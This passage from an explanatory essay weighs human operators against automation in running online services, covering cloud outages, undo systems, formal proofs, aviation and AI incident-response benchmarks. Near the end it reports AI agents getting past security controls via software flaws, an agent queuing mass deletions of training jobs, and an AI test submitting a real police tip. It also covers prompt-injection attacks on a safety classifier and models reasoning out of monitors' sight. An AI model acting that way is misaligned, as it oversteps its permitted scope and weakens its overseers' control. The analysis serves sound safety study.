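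The police tip may have had a simpler cause. A model that has to invent tasks for random web pages will sometimes reach a page with a form, and filling it in is an obvious task. Nothing prevented the model from submitting the form on a real site. No operator made a mistake, so this was a failure of automation. Much of the fault lay in the design of the test, because blocking submissions to outside websites would have prevented the tip even if the model had behaved just as badly.

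### What a few incidents can show

One incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, and is often enough to justify a repair. A single outage gave AWS reason to fix the race condition that caused it. The incidents also show which checks were missing, such as a file size limit or a delay before deletion, so engineers elsewhere can look for the same gaps in their own systems.

These cases all became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often automation fails or whether it causes more harm than it prevents. The ones involving AI agents probably attracted more attention than an engineer's typing error would have. This selection also exaggerates how often people have to intervene. If the Enactors had restored the missing addresses within a second, AWS would have had no reason to publish a report. The same caution applies to Nash's count of incidents that required human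 intervention.

Suppose the DynamoDB software had made one update a minute for five years, or about 2.6 million updates, before its first serious failure. Operators who made one slip in every 10,000 updates would have made about 260 errors. Most of these might have affected a single record for a few minutes, so together they could still have done less damage than one outage of more than 14 hours. AWS has not published the number of updates or the number of failures its software avoided. People could not keep hundreds of thousands of changing records up to date by hand, so the realistic alternative to this software was better automation.

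A comparison with people is more practical for AI agents, because engineers still make many of the same changes themselves. Amazon has said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. But it has released no data that would let others check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. A fair test would count the changes that agents and engineers each made to similar systems, the damage that followed, and the problems each caught in time.

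## How far can human error be reduced without handing over the decision?

Engineers can catch many operator errors before customers notice them and limit the damage from many others. In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2004), volunteers made 42 mistakes while running a small auction site. The researchers' checking system would have detected 28 of them, with a person still making every decision.

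### Before the action

The 21 volunteers ranged from graduate students to professional administrators. They carried out 43 tasks, such as adding a server or finding a fault the researchers had planted. They had a diagram of the system, written instructions and a live display of how many requests the site was handling. Even so, 12 of the 14 people who added an application server made mistakes. Five of them shut down both web servers at once, which took the whole site offline.

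Three beginners edited a settings file but forgot to add the new server's name to the last line. The server started normally but never received a request. A checklist guards against this kind of lapse by making people confirm steps they know but may forget. An item such as "Check that the new server is receiving requests" would probably have helped those who never looked, though it might not have helped those who looked in the wrong log file. Every group in the experiment had written instructions, so the results can't show how many mistakes the instructions prevented.

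Training did not eliminate mistakes either. The five experts made them in a large share of their tasks, but they also did most of the hardest tasks, so the result doesn't show that experience is useless.

The interface led to some mistakes. Some operators read in a log message that the web server might be busy and that they should raise a certain limit, and they raised it without considering whether that was the real problem. A better interface in a newer version of the web server exposed three mistakes by checking the grammar of the settings file before the server started. But the check could not detect a missing setting, so the file passed when one expert left out the rule for passing requests to the application servers.

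A second reviewer can look for errors of that kind, but extra reviewers help most when they miss errors independently. If three independent reviewers each catch half of all errors, they will let through only one in eight. Real reviewers are seldom independent, because they read the same document with the same gaps, and each may count on the others to be careful. At Optus, three reviewers approved the wrong upgrade method, and having a partner made no difference to the students in Skitka's experiment. A reviewer who sees different evidence, such as the result of a trial run, probably helps more than another reader of the same plan.

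### A limit on what one command can remove

On 28 February 2017, an operator at Amazon Web Services was investigating why the billing system for S3, its storage service, was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the operator was authorized and was following an established procedure. At 9:37 am Pacific time, the operator ran a command to remove a few servers, but one input was wrong, and the command removed many more.

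The extra servers supported two other parts of S3. One tracks where every stored object is, and the other finds space for new objects. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a complete restart. AWS had not completely restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since then, so the restart took longer than expected. S3 was working normally again at 1:54 pm, more than four hours after the command.

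AWS then changed the tool in two ways. It now removes servers more slowly, and it refuses to take any part of the system below the minimum capacity that part needs. Suppose a subsystem has N servers and needs at least M, the tool removes v servers a minute, and someone notices the error after t minutes. The most that one wrong command can remove is

the smaller of v × t and N − M

If a tool removes servers from a fleet of 1,000 at five a minute and an operator takes ten minutes to notice a mistake, the fleet loses at most 50 servers. If nobody notices, a minimum of 800 servers makes the tool stop after removing 200, however large a number the operator typed.

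Training would have helped little here, because the operator already knew what to do. The limit also works when the operator has misunderstood the task, or when a script runs the command. Bainbridge recommended this kind of check in 1983, arguing that designers should usually check an action's effects rather than the steps leading to it, because checking effects does not assume there is only one right way to do the job.

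A limit protects only against the effects its designers thought of. A cap on how many servers one command may remove would not have prevented GitLab's data loss, which came from wiping a single server. Engineers also have to update limits as the service grows. Operators sometimes have good reason to exceed a limit in an emergency, so most limits need an override, which people may start using out of habit.

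### Trying a change on part of the system

In a staged rollout, operators apply a change to a small part of the live system first and watch for trouble before going further. The chance of seeing a fault depends on how much traffic that part handles. If a fault affects a share f of requests, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a trial of 10,000 requests and a 95% chance in a trial of 30,000, but someone or something still has to notice it.

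The formula assumes that the trial resembles the full system, which it often doesn't. Azure's trial covered a different kind of storage, and Microsoft's email defect appeared only under peak load. Cloudflare introduced its change gradually, but the file that the change corrupted went out all at once.

Nagaraja and colleagues tested a stricter method that exposes no customers to the trial. The operator makes the change on a machine temporarily isolated from the rest of the live system. Software sends this machine copies of real requests and compares its answers with those of an unchanged machine. If the answers match for long enough, the operator returns the machine to service without altering its settings.

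The researchers estimated that testing on a separate copy of the site would have caught 17 of the 42 mistakes, compared with 28 for their method. The main reason is that after testing a change on the copy, an operator must repeat some of it on the live system and can make a mistake then. The figure of 17 relies on the researchers' judgement of what operators would have noticed, so the gap between the methods is less certain than it appears.

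Most of the 14 mistakes the method missed did not involve faulty changes. They included restarting software unnecessarily and proposing to replace working hardware, and comparing answers can't reveal a wrong diagnosis. The method also has nothing to compare with when a change is supposed to alter the answers. Copying every request used an extra 24% to 39% of a web server's processor, and copying only a sample reduced this to between 15% and 25%.

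If a trial goes badly, the operator can roll back, which means restoring the previous version. Software can also do this automatically when errors pass a threshold that someone has set. Automatic rollback is much faster than the half-hour Azure's engineers needed, but, like theirs, it can fail because a stuck machine may not accept the old version. Restoring the old version also does not repair data that the new one has damaged.

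### Undo

Operators usually repair damaged data from a backup, which loses everything that has happened since. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system that avoids this loss. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and it throws away real messages for several hours. The operator can then take three steps:

1. **Rewind:** restore the whole system, including the operating system, to a moment before the error.
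2. **Repair:** correct the filter, or make any other change.
3. **Replay:** run everything users did since that moment again, this time on the repaired system.

The third step is possible because a program between the users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it. The record contains what the user wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did. The faulty filter therefore can't corrupt it, and the lost messages arrive properly when the system replays their delivery.

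The overhead was modest even in 2003. The median session for reading mail took about half a second longer. A 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of records for 10,000 users. Rewinding a system with that many users took almost ten minutes, and replaying half an hour of peak activity took about 23 minutes.

Replay can change results that users have already seen. For example, a message that someone has read may disappear because the corrected filter rejects it. The software detects such conflicts and applies a remedy the designers chose for that application. It cannot take back anything that has left the system, such as an email to another company, and the same would be true of a payment.

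Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with people. Ding, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing*, reports that 12 students carried out repairs in seven scenarios, and that in every scenario the system mishandled far fewer messages when the students had undo. The test was small and used only one mail server, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool, though they also identified behaviour that needed improvement.

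The case for undo does not depend on people making fewer errors. If a system runs for an average of F hours between failures and takes R hours to repair, the share of time it is available is

F / (F + R)

Halving the time it takes to repair a service has the same effect on availability as doubling the time between failures. A service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes two hours to repair is available 99.8% of the time, and either improvement raises this to 99.9%. Faster repair may be easier to achieve, since it helps with errors nobody foresaw. But customers still experience the failure before it is repaired. Nagaraja and colleagues concluded that undo alone would have exposed customers to almost all the mistakes in their experiment, apart from those with no immediate effect. Undo therefore works better when combined with checking changes beforehand.

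### Fewer settings and looser coupling

Wrong settings accounted for 24 of the 42 mistakes, so removing settings is an obvious remedy. If an operator has a 1% chance of getting each setting wrong, independently, the chance of at least one error is 39% with 50 settings and 10% with ten. The three beginners who forgot the last line of the file would not have needed it if the software had worked out the list of servers itself. But the designer then makes the choice for everyone, and a designer's error affects every customer who would have chosen differently.

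Looser coupling means that the parts of a system depend less on one another, so an error in one does less harm to the rest. For the first two hours of the S3 outage, AWS could not update the page showing customers which services were working, because the tool for updating it relied on S3. AWS has since made that tool run across several regions. It also brought forward work on dividing S3 into small "cells", which engineers can test and restart separately. If a service has 20 equal cells and a command can reach only one, even the worst command affects only about 5% of the service.

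Ding describes an experiment in which researchers planted faults in an auction site built from small parts that kept their important data elsewhere and could retry requests. When they restarted the whole application after each fault, 11,752 requests failed, compared with 233 when they restarted only the faulty parts. A partial restart cannot correct a wrong setting or repair damaged stored data, so it complements undo.

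### Memory-safe languages

Programmers' errors also create work for operators, who have to install the fixes. Many security flaws arise when a program reads or writes memory it should not, for example past the end of a list. C and C++ largely leave programmers to prevent this themselves. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects code it cannot show to be safe, except in sections the programmer marks as exempt.

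Google has been writing more of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

For the same amount of code, Google finds about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust than in C and C++. Engineers also roll back Rust changes a quarter as often and spend 25% less time reviewing them. The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Teams may choose Rust for newer and cleaner parts of the system, and people have had less time to find flaws in recent code. But other explanations would have to be very strong to account for most of a thousandfold difference. For operators, the lower rollback rate matters most, because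 it suggests fewer of the changes they install turn out to be bad.

Rust does not prevent all memory errors. *Rust in Android* describes a memory flaw that Google found in Rust code before release. Rust also does not prevent many other kinds of error. For example, the Cloudflare program that crashed on an oversized file was written in Rust.

### What a proof covers

Testing can miss an error that occurs only after an unlikely combination of events. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* points out that people are bad at judging how rare such combinations are in a system that handles millions of requests a second. At one million requests a second, an event that occurs once in a billion requests happens about every 17 minutes.

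Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof. Engineers write down exactly what the system must do, then use software to show that a design or program meets that requirement in every case the description allows. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a range of methods used at AWS. The strictest include TLA+, a language for describing designs precisely. In one method closer to testing, engineers run a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing and order of messages, so they can recreate the exact sequence that caused an earlier bug.

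AWS has also applied verification to the program that decides whether each request is allowed. Its services call this program a billion times a second, according to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025). The engineers wanted to be sure that each change did only what they intended and did not alter results for existing customers. Verification suits this problem because the engineers can state the requirement precisely and an error would affect almost everything.

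A proof depends on several assumptions:

- **The requirement is the right one.** A proved permission program will correctly allow a deletion by someone who holds a token with too much power.
- **The description matches the system.** A proof about a design does not cover a programmer's error in turning it into code.
- **The surroundings behave as described.** The proof may assume that disks keep what programs write to them, or that messages arrive unaltered.
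- **The proof tools are correct.** An error in the checker could let a false proof through.

The race condition at DynamoDB shows how much formal methods depend on the engineer's description of the design. A model checker could have found the order of events that caused the outage if an engineer had described an Enactor's age check and its write as two steps, with any delay in between. With the check and the write described as one step, the engineer could have proved the design safe, and the outage would still have happened. AWS had been using formal methods for more than a decade by then, but it did not say in its account of the outage whether anyone had applied them to this software.

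Because of state explosion, engineers mostly verify small, critical parts. The surrounding settings, and the operators who change them, usually remain outside the proof.

### The 87% in Uptime's survey

Many people in the industry believe these methods could prevent most outages. Donnellan and colleagues report that Uptime surveyed 98 people whose organisations had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years, and 87% said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

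This is weak evidence, mainly because the respondents already knew what had gone wrong. Suppose an organisation has 200 weaknesses and can repair 20 a year. After an outage, everyone can see which weakness mattered and that someone could have repaired it. But if the organisation had chosen its 20 repairs at random, it would have had a one in ten chance of including that weakness. So nearly every outage could be avoidable in hindsight, even though a realistic repair programme would have prevented only a few.

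"Better management, processes or configuration" also covers almost any remedy except new equipment. The survey did not test whether organisations that made such improvements then had fewer outages, or whether the improvements caused new problems. The figure was seven percentage points higher than in 2024, but with 98 respondents that rise could be due to chance. At most, the answers suggest that few managers regard their outages as bad luck, which is a reason to try the cheaper remedies and measure the results.

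### The cost of suppressing variation

Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to the aim of making people behave more uniformly. They work in resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep systems working as well as how they fail. In *The ironies of human factors*, they distinguish "work-as-imagined", what designers and managers think people do, from "work-as-done", what people actually do. The two always differ because nobody can foresee every situation. People close the gap by adapting, so a rule that prevents them from adapting also removes a defence.

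In one of their examples, a new monitoring system for heart surgery did not show anaesthetists what they needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, staff rearranged the channels and windows until it did. They came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to create it every time. An inspector who compared their work with the manual might have recorded this as a departure from procedure.

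Another example is the 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots who had flown earlier models needed no further training, and the pilots did not know about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the pilots had no suitable procedure to follow and had been denied the knowledge they needed to improvise. The case supports their warning against training people only for expected tasks, but it also supports better training and procedures, which are among the methods they criticise.

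Adaptation can also do harm. The Azure engineer who skipped the remaining stages was adapting a rule to a change that seemed low-risk. In the auction-site experiment, operators who had misdiagnosed a fault changed settings throughout the system, and one of them brought the site to a standstill. Hollnagel and Dekker give cases where variation helped, but they don't count how often it helps or hurts.

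Whether operators' judgement prevents more problems than it causes depends largely on how well the procedure fits the work. Suppose the procedure is right for 98% of 10,000 tasks. Suppose also that operators who are free to use their judgement wrongly depart from it in 1% of the tasks it fits, and find a better course in half of the tasks it does not fit. They cause 98 problems and prevent 100. If the procedure is right for 99.9% of tasks, they still cause about 100 problems but prevent only five.

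Strict procedure therefore makes most sense for familiar work, especially when an error is hard to reverse or when other people need to know exactly what the operator will do. It suits diverting traffic before isolating a firewall better than finding the cause of a new kind of outage. It also helps only if the procedure is right, and the Optus engineer followed one that was wrong.

A guardrail avoids part of this conflict because it restricts the result but not the method. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variation within acceptable limits without forcing people to comply. An operator repairing S3 can still remove servers in any order and for any reason, as long as enough remain.

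### Automation that leaves the choice to a person

Guardrails, trial comparisons and undo are all forms of automation and can have defects, but each has a narrow function. The S3 tool can slow or refuse a command, but it does not decide that a server should be removed. Brown and Patterson's software restores an earlier state, while a person chooses which state to restore and what to repair.

Automatic rollback is a borderline case, because the software decides by itself to reverse a change, which puts that decision at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. But the software can choose only between the new version and the previous one, and people selected both versions and set the threshold. Engineers can test rollback thoroughly because it doesn't have to diagnose the fault. It can't repair a fault that both versions share, so a person has to take over when going back doesn't help.

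The same limits can restrain a machine that makes decisions. After its 2025 outage, AWS promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when automatic health checks fail, much as the S3 cap limits how much an operator's command can remove.

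## When does giving the decision to a machine lower the risk?

Giving a machine the decision lowers the risk when its errors would do less total harm than a person's in the same job. Counting errors is not enough to show this, because some errors do far more harm than others, and because a person and a machine checking the same work often miss the same things.

### Expected loss per action

Suppose a reviewer decides whether each of an AI agent's actions may go ahead. The expected loss per action is

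p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × C

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses, H is the harm of a miss, f is the share of harmless actions the reviewer wrongly stops and C is the cost of each of these false alarms.

The formula applies whether the reviewer is a person, a machine or both together. If either of two reviewers can stop an action, m is the share of dangerous actions that both miss, and f is the share of harmless actions that at least one stops. Adding a second reviewer reduces misses but increases false alarms.

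Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers and a classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, supplies the miss rates:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers alone missed 86.4% of the commands, the classifier alone missed 11.0%, and the two together missed 10.4%. Adding the testers to the classifier raised the number of stopped commands only from 937 to 943.

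Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that each dangerous action that gets through does $5,000 of damage. Over 10,000 actions, the damage would come to about $43,200 with the testers alone, $5,500 with the classifier alone and $5,200 with both. False alarms hardly change the comparison. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as in Anthropic's March figures, it would raise about 40 false alarms, which would add $80 if each causes $2 of delay.

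The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, which matters more here. Reviewing 10,000 actions at five seconds each takes about 14 hours, which costs about $1,400 at $100 an hour. The review would prevent only about $285 of the damage that the classifier lets through.

Human review pays for itself, however, when a miss is very costly. At $1 million per miss, the same inattentive person would prevent about $57,000 of damage for the same $1,400. The break-even point is about $24,000 per miss if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about $2.4 million if one in 100,000 is.

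### Why overlap matters

If the testers and the classifier had made their errors independently, 9.5% of the commands (86.4% × 11.0%) would have got past both. Together they would have stopped about 953 commands instead of 943. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance. It probably arose because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and machines.

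A company choosing a second reviewer therefore needs to know what share of the first reviewer's misses the second would catch. A reviewer with a good overall record may add little if it catches the same easy cases as the first.

A careful reviewer could still add a lot. Suppose an engineer who knows the system stops 80% of dangerous commands. If the engineer's errors are independent of the classifier's, the two together stop about 1,030 of the 1,053, and the share missed falls from 11% to about 2%. If their errors overlap as much as the testers' errors did with the classifier's, they stop only about 972. In either case the engineer adds more than the six commands the testers added. But nobody can review 10,000 actions that carefully, so it makes sense to save such careful review for the few actions that could do great harm.

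The result also depends on whether people can overrule the classifier. If the testers had been able to, and had made the same decisions as in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both they and the classifier stopped would have been blocked. Real users would probably look harder at a command that a classifier had just flagged, and so block more than 137. But letting people cancel the classifier's blocks can still make detection worse, which can't happen if they can only add blocks of their own.

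### When people have the final say

Experiments in other fields suggest that this is a common problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

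| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| With the AI, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| With people, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

In the experiments, AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

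One set of experiments tested different tasks with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI's 73%. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, better than either alone.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Assigning people and the AI separate parts of the work in advance looked more promising, but only three experiments had tried it and the benefit could have been due to chance.

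The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's. The results also varied widely, and in most of the tasks people chose from a fixed set of answers. An average score can also give a trivial error the same weight as a disastrous one, so an operator who lowers the average slightly may still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

Combining human and machine judgments works better when their errors differ. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because the two tended to make different mistakes that cancelled out. This is a single study of written cases, and pooling several opinions differs greatly from having one tired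 person approve a machine's decisions.

### Better on ordinary days, worse when the machine fails

A machine that decides well most of the time can still raise the risk if people cope badly when it stops working. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, and calculated rank correlations between automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when people had to take over after it broke down (−0.34, from nine).

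The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever failing to take over from the automation would have serious consequences.

The correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to come from only two experiments, and a ranking shows which condition was better but not by how much. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such a system is essentially unpredictable. The direction of the results fits what happened to the crew of Air France flight 447, but an operations team can't use these figures to calculate how much automation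 is too much.

### Waymo's cars

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no human driver to take over. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, they had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities.

The cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so that human drivers would have had. They had about three that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so. The reduction was larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15, compared with an expected 404) than for rear-end crashes (88, compared with an expected 169).

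Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with a federal regulator, and it publishes enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. The figures for human drivers come mostly from police records. Because people do not report every crash, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from those records. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

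The human figures in this comparison exclude freeways, and the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Within those limits, the comparison is strong evidence that a machine can make fast, dangerous decisions better than the average person without anyone approving them. We can infer little from it about software repair, where the systems change every day and nobody has counted anything like 271 million miles of comparable work.

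### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Two decision-makers can be more dangerous than one if nobody has settled which of them prevails. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns of other aircraft and, if a collision is close, orders one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German accident investigators set out the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

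| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
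| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | The aircraft collide |

A co-pilot on the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both the Tupolev and the Boeing kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

The controller had noticed the conflict too late. He was alone at two workstations because the company had for years let the other night controller rest when traffic was light, and he was busy with a third aircraft. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and cut off the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

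The controller also did not know what TCAS had ordered. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the order, and he missed the message. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend and had turned his attention back to the third aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite, unless following it would be too dangerous. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees.

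There are good reasons to give TCAS priority in this case. The aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres per second in the dark, so neither crew could have avoided the other by sight. TCAS also coordinates its orders to the two crews, whereas the controller was directing only one of them. Its priority covers only a few seconds of climbing or descending, and controllers direct the rest of the flight.

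Operators and AI agents who repair the same service need a similar rule. If an engineer moves traffic from one group of machines to another while an agent is restarting the second group, the two actions could take the service down, even though each may be sensible alone.

### How well AI agents repair live systems

AI agents can now repair many faults in test systems, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace an operator. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 repair tasks on working copies of real business software and of a chat service like Slack. Each agent had an hour to find and fix a planted fault. Software then checked for three minutes whether the service could handle new traffic. It also checked whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and whether the agent had stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data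 intact.

The best of ten combinations of model and software passed 64.3% of the time. Some of the agents that failed had misdiagnosed the fault, while others left the repair incomplete or broke something else. With only 20 tasks, the true rate for similar faults could be well above or below 64%.

Agents score higher when the checks are easier. On SREGym, another benchmark, they diagnosed up to 72.6% of faults and fixed up to 78.5%. SREGym presents one incident at a time and counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

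In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conditions more like a very bad shift. They planted about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and gave the agents only the alerts and other signals to work from. An agent earned a third of the marks for linking a fault to its alerts, another third for also finding its source and the last third for repairing it. Attempting a forbidden action halved the total. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and successful repairs were rare.

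This schedule was deliberately harsher than ordinary operations. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it, and an agent had less than two minutes to work before it had to start a new session. An experienced engineer might not have repaired many faults in that time either. The agents ran on only two AI models, including Kimi K2.5, and stronger models may do better.

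An agent that finds the cause of an incident may still choose a bad repair. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark called R2Act, in which agents chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In another benchmark, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. These results suggest automating diagnosis before repair, which is also safer because reading logs rarely breaks anything.

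### Agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, software engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues that companies should let agents answer every alert and wake an engineer only for problems the agents can't solve. Companies set alarm thresholds high because false alarms wake engineers. If an agent can investigate an alarm for almost nothing, companies can lower those thresholds and catch small problems before they grow.

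Tane is building a company on this idea, but parts of it already work. In *Claude on call*, an Anthropic engineer describes how a colleague reported at ten in the evening that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. The engineer would once have spent about an hour on such a problem. But these were tests of new code, so a wrong answer would have done less damage than a bad repair to a service customers were using.

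Tane suggests starting with the alarm that people most often ignore. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access would post its diagnosis before any engineer looked, and the team would compare its diagnoses with the engineers' own. This trial is easy and safe, but it mainly tests how well the agent dismisses false alarms. If the alarm goes off ten times a day and only 1% of alarms are real, the trial will probably include just one or two real incidents. An agent that dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time.

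When an agent has to change code, Tane wants it to write the fix and present the evidence, so that the engineer only has to approve or reject it. Reviewing a full explanation should be easier than judging a command alone, and users do reject many more of Claude Code's plans than its commands. But an engineer who approves fixes all day may stop reading them closely.

Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about complex ones in which an agent attempts a fix, makes things worse and tries again. The people who step in would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has done since, and they might even have to fight the agent for control.

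Hochstein bases part of his argument on Ashby's law, the control theory principle that a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. An agent is complex enough to handle many situations, but that complexity also makes its behaviour harder to predict. He gives the example of security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls, something that would seem unreasonable if a colleague did it to finish a task.

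The disagreement is largely about how often an agent makes an incident worse, and by how much. Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to end an outage. An agent ends 64% of outages in ten minutes and hands the rest to a person after ten minutes, so those last 70. The average outage then falls to about 32 minutes. Now suppose that in 5% of all outages, all among those it fails to end, the agent does so much damage that repair takes 12 hours. The average rises to 64 minutes, slightly longer than with no agent. The agent shortens the average outage only if it does this much damage in fewer than about 4.4% of outages.

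A company can't tell from a pass rate alone which side of that point an agent is on. It would also need to know what happens when the agent fails, especially whether it stops and asks for help in time. The company can also limit the damage by capping the number of repairs an agent may attempt, recording each one and giving operators a switch that stops the agent immediately.

### Conditions for delegation

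Lack of time is one of the strongest reasons to delegate a decision to a machine. Suppose a person responds to a fault in ten minutes and chooses the wrong action 5% of the time, while a machine responds in ten seconds and is wrong 15% of the time. The machine does less harm on average unless a wrong action adds more than about 98 minutes to the outage. If the person can respond in two minutes, that threshold falls to about 18 minutes.

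The task also has to be clear enough for a test to show whether the machine did it correctly. "Keep these aircraft apart" and "never run fewer than 800 servers" are clear enough. "Clean up the old files" is too vague unless the instructions say which files and whose.

A mistake does less harm when it can be undone and someone notices it in time. If an operator can restore a deleted database for 48 hours, a machine can make more mistakes before its expected loss exceeds that of a person making the same decisions. Reversibility also makes it safer for a team to let the machine act on a small part of the live system and learn from its errors.

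Evidence that a machine performs well has to come from enough relevant cases. If a machine passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and tried each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models with a classifier on. But repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent, so it is safer to set n at 72, which means the failure rate on similar attacks could be as high as about 4%.

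The tests should also include cases that the developers have not seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is better evidence of a general improvement than a perfect score on the attacks Anthropic had studied would be.

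Even a well-tested machine will sometimes be wrong, so it needs independent checks. At Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A plain program that refuses to delete more than a few jobs at once would probably have stopped them too, and would be less likely than a second AI model to share the agent's misunderstanding. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so checks that rely on reading a model's reasoning may become less useful.

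These conditions can conflict, most often when a machine is fast enough to help but its mistakes are permanent. How much time there is and whether the effects are reversible suggest different arrangements:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Seconds to act** | The machine acts, and people review it afterwards | A thoroughly tested automatic response, or a different design |
| **Minutes or more** | The machine acts within limits if tests show it does better | A person decides after a careful review, and software checks the effect |

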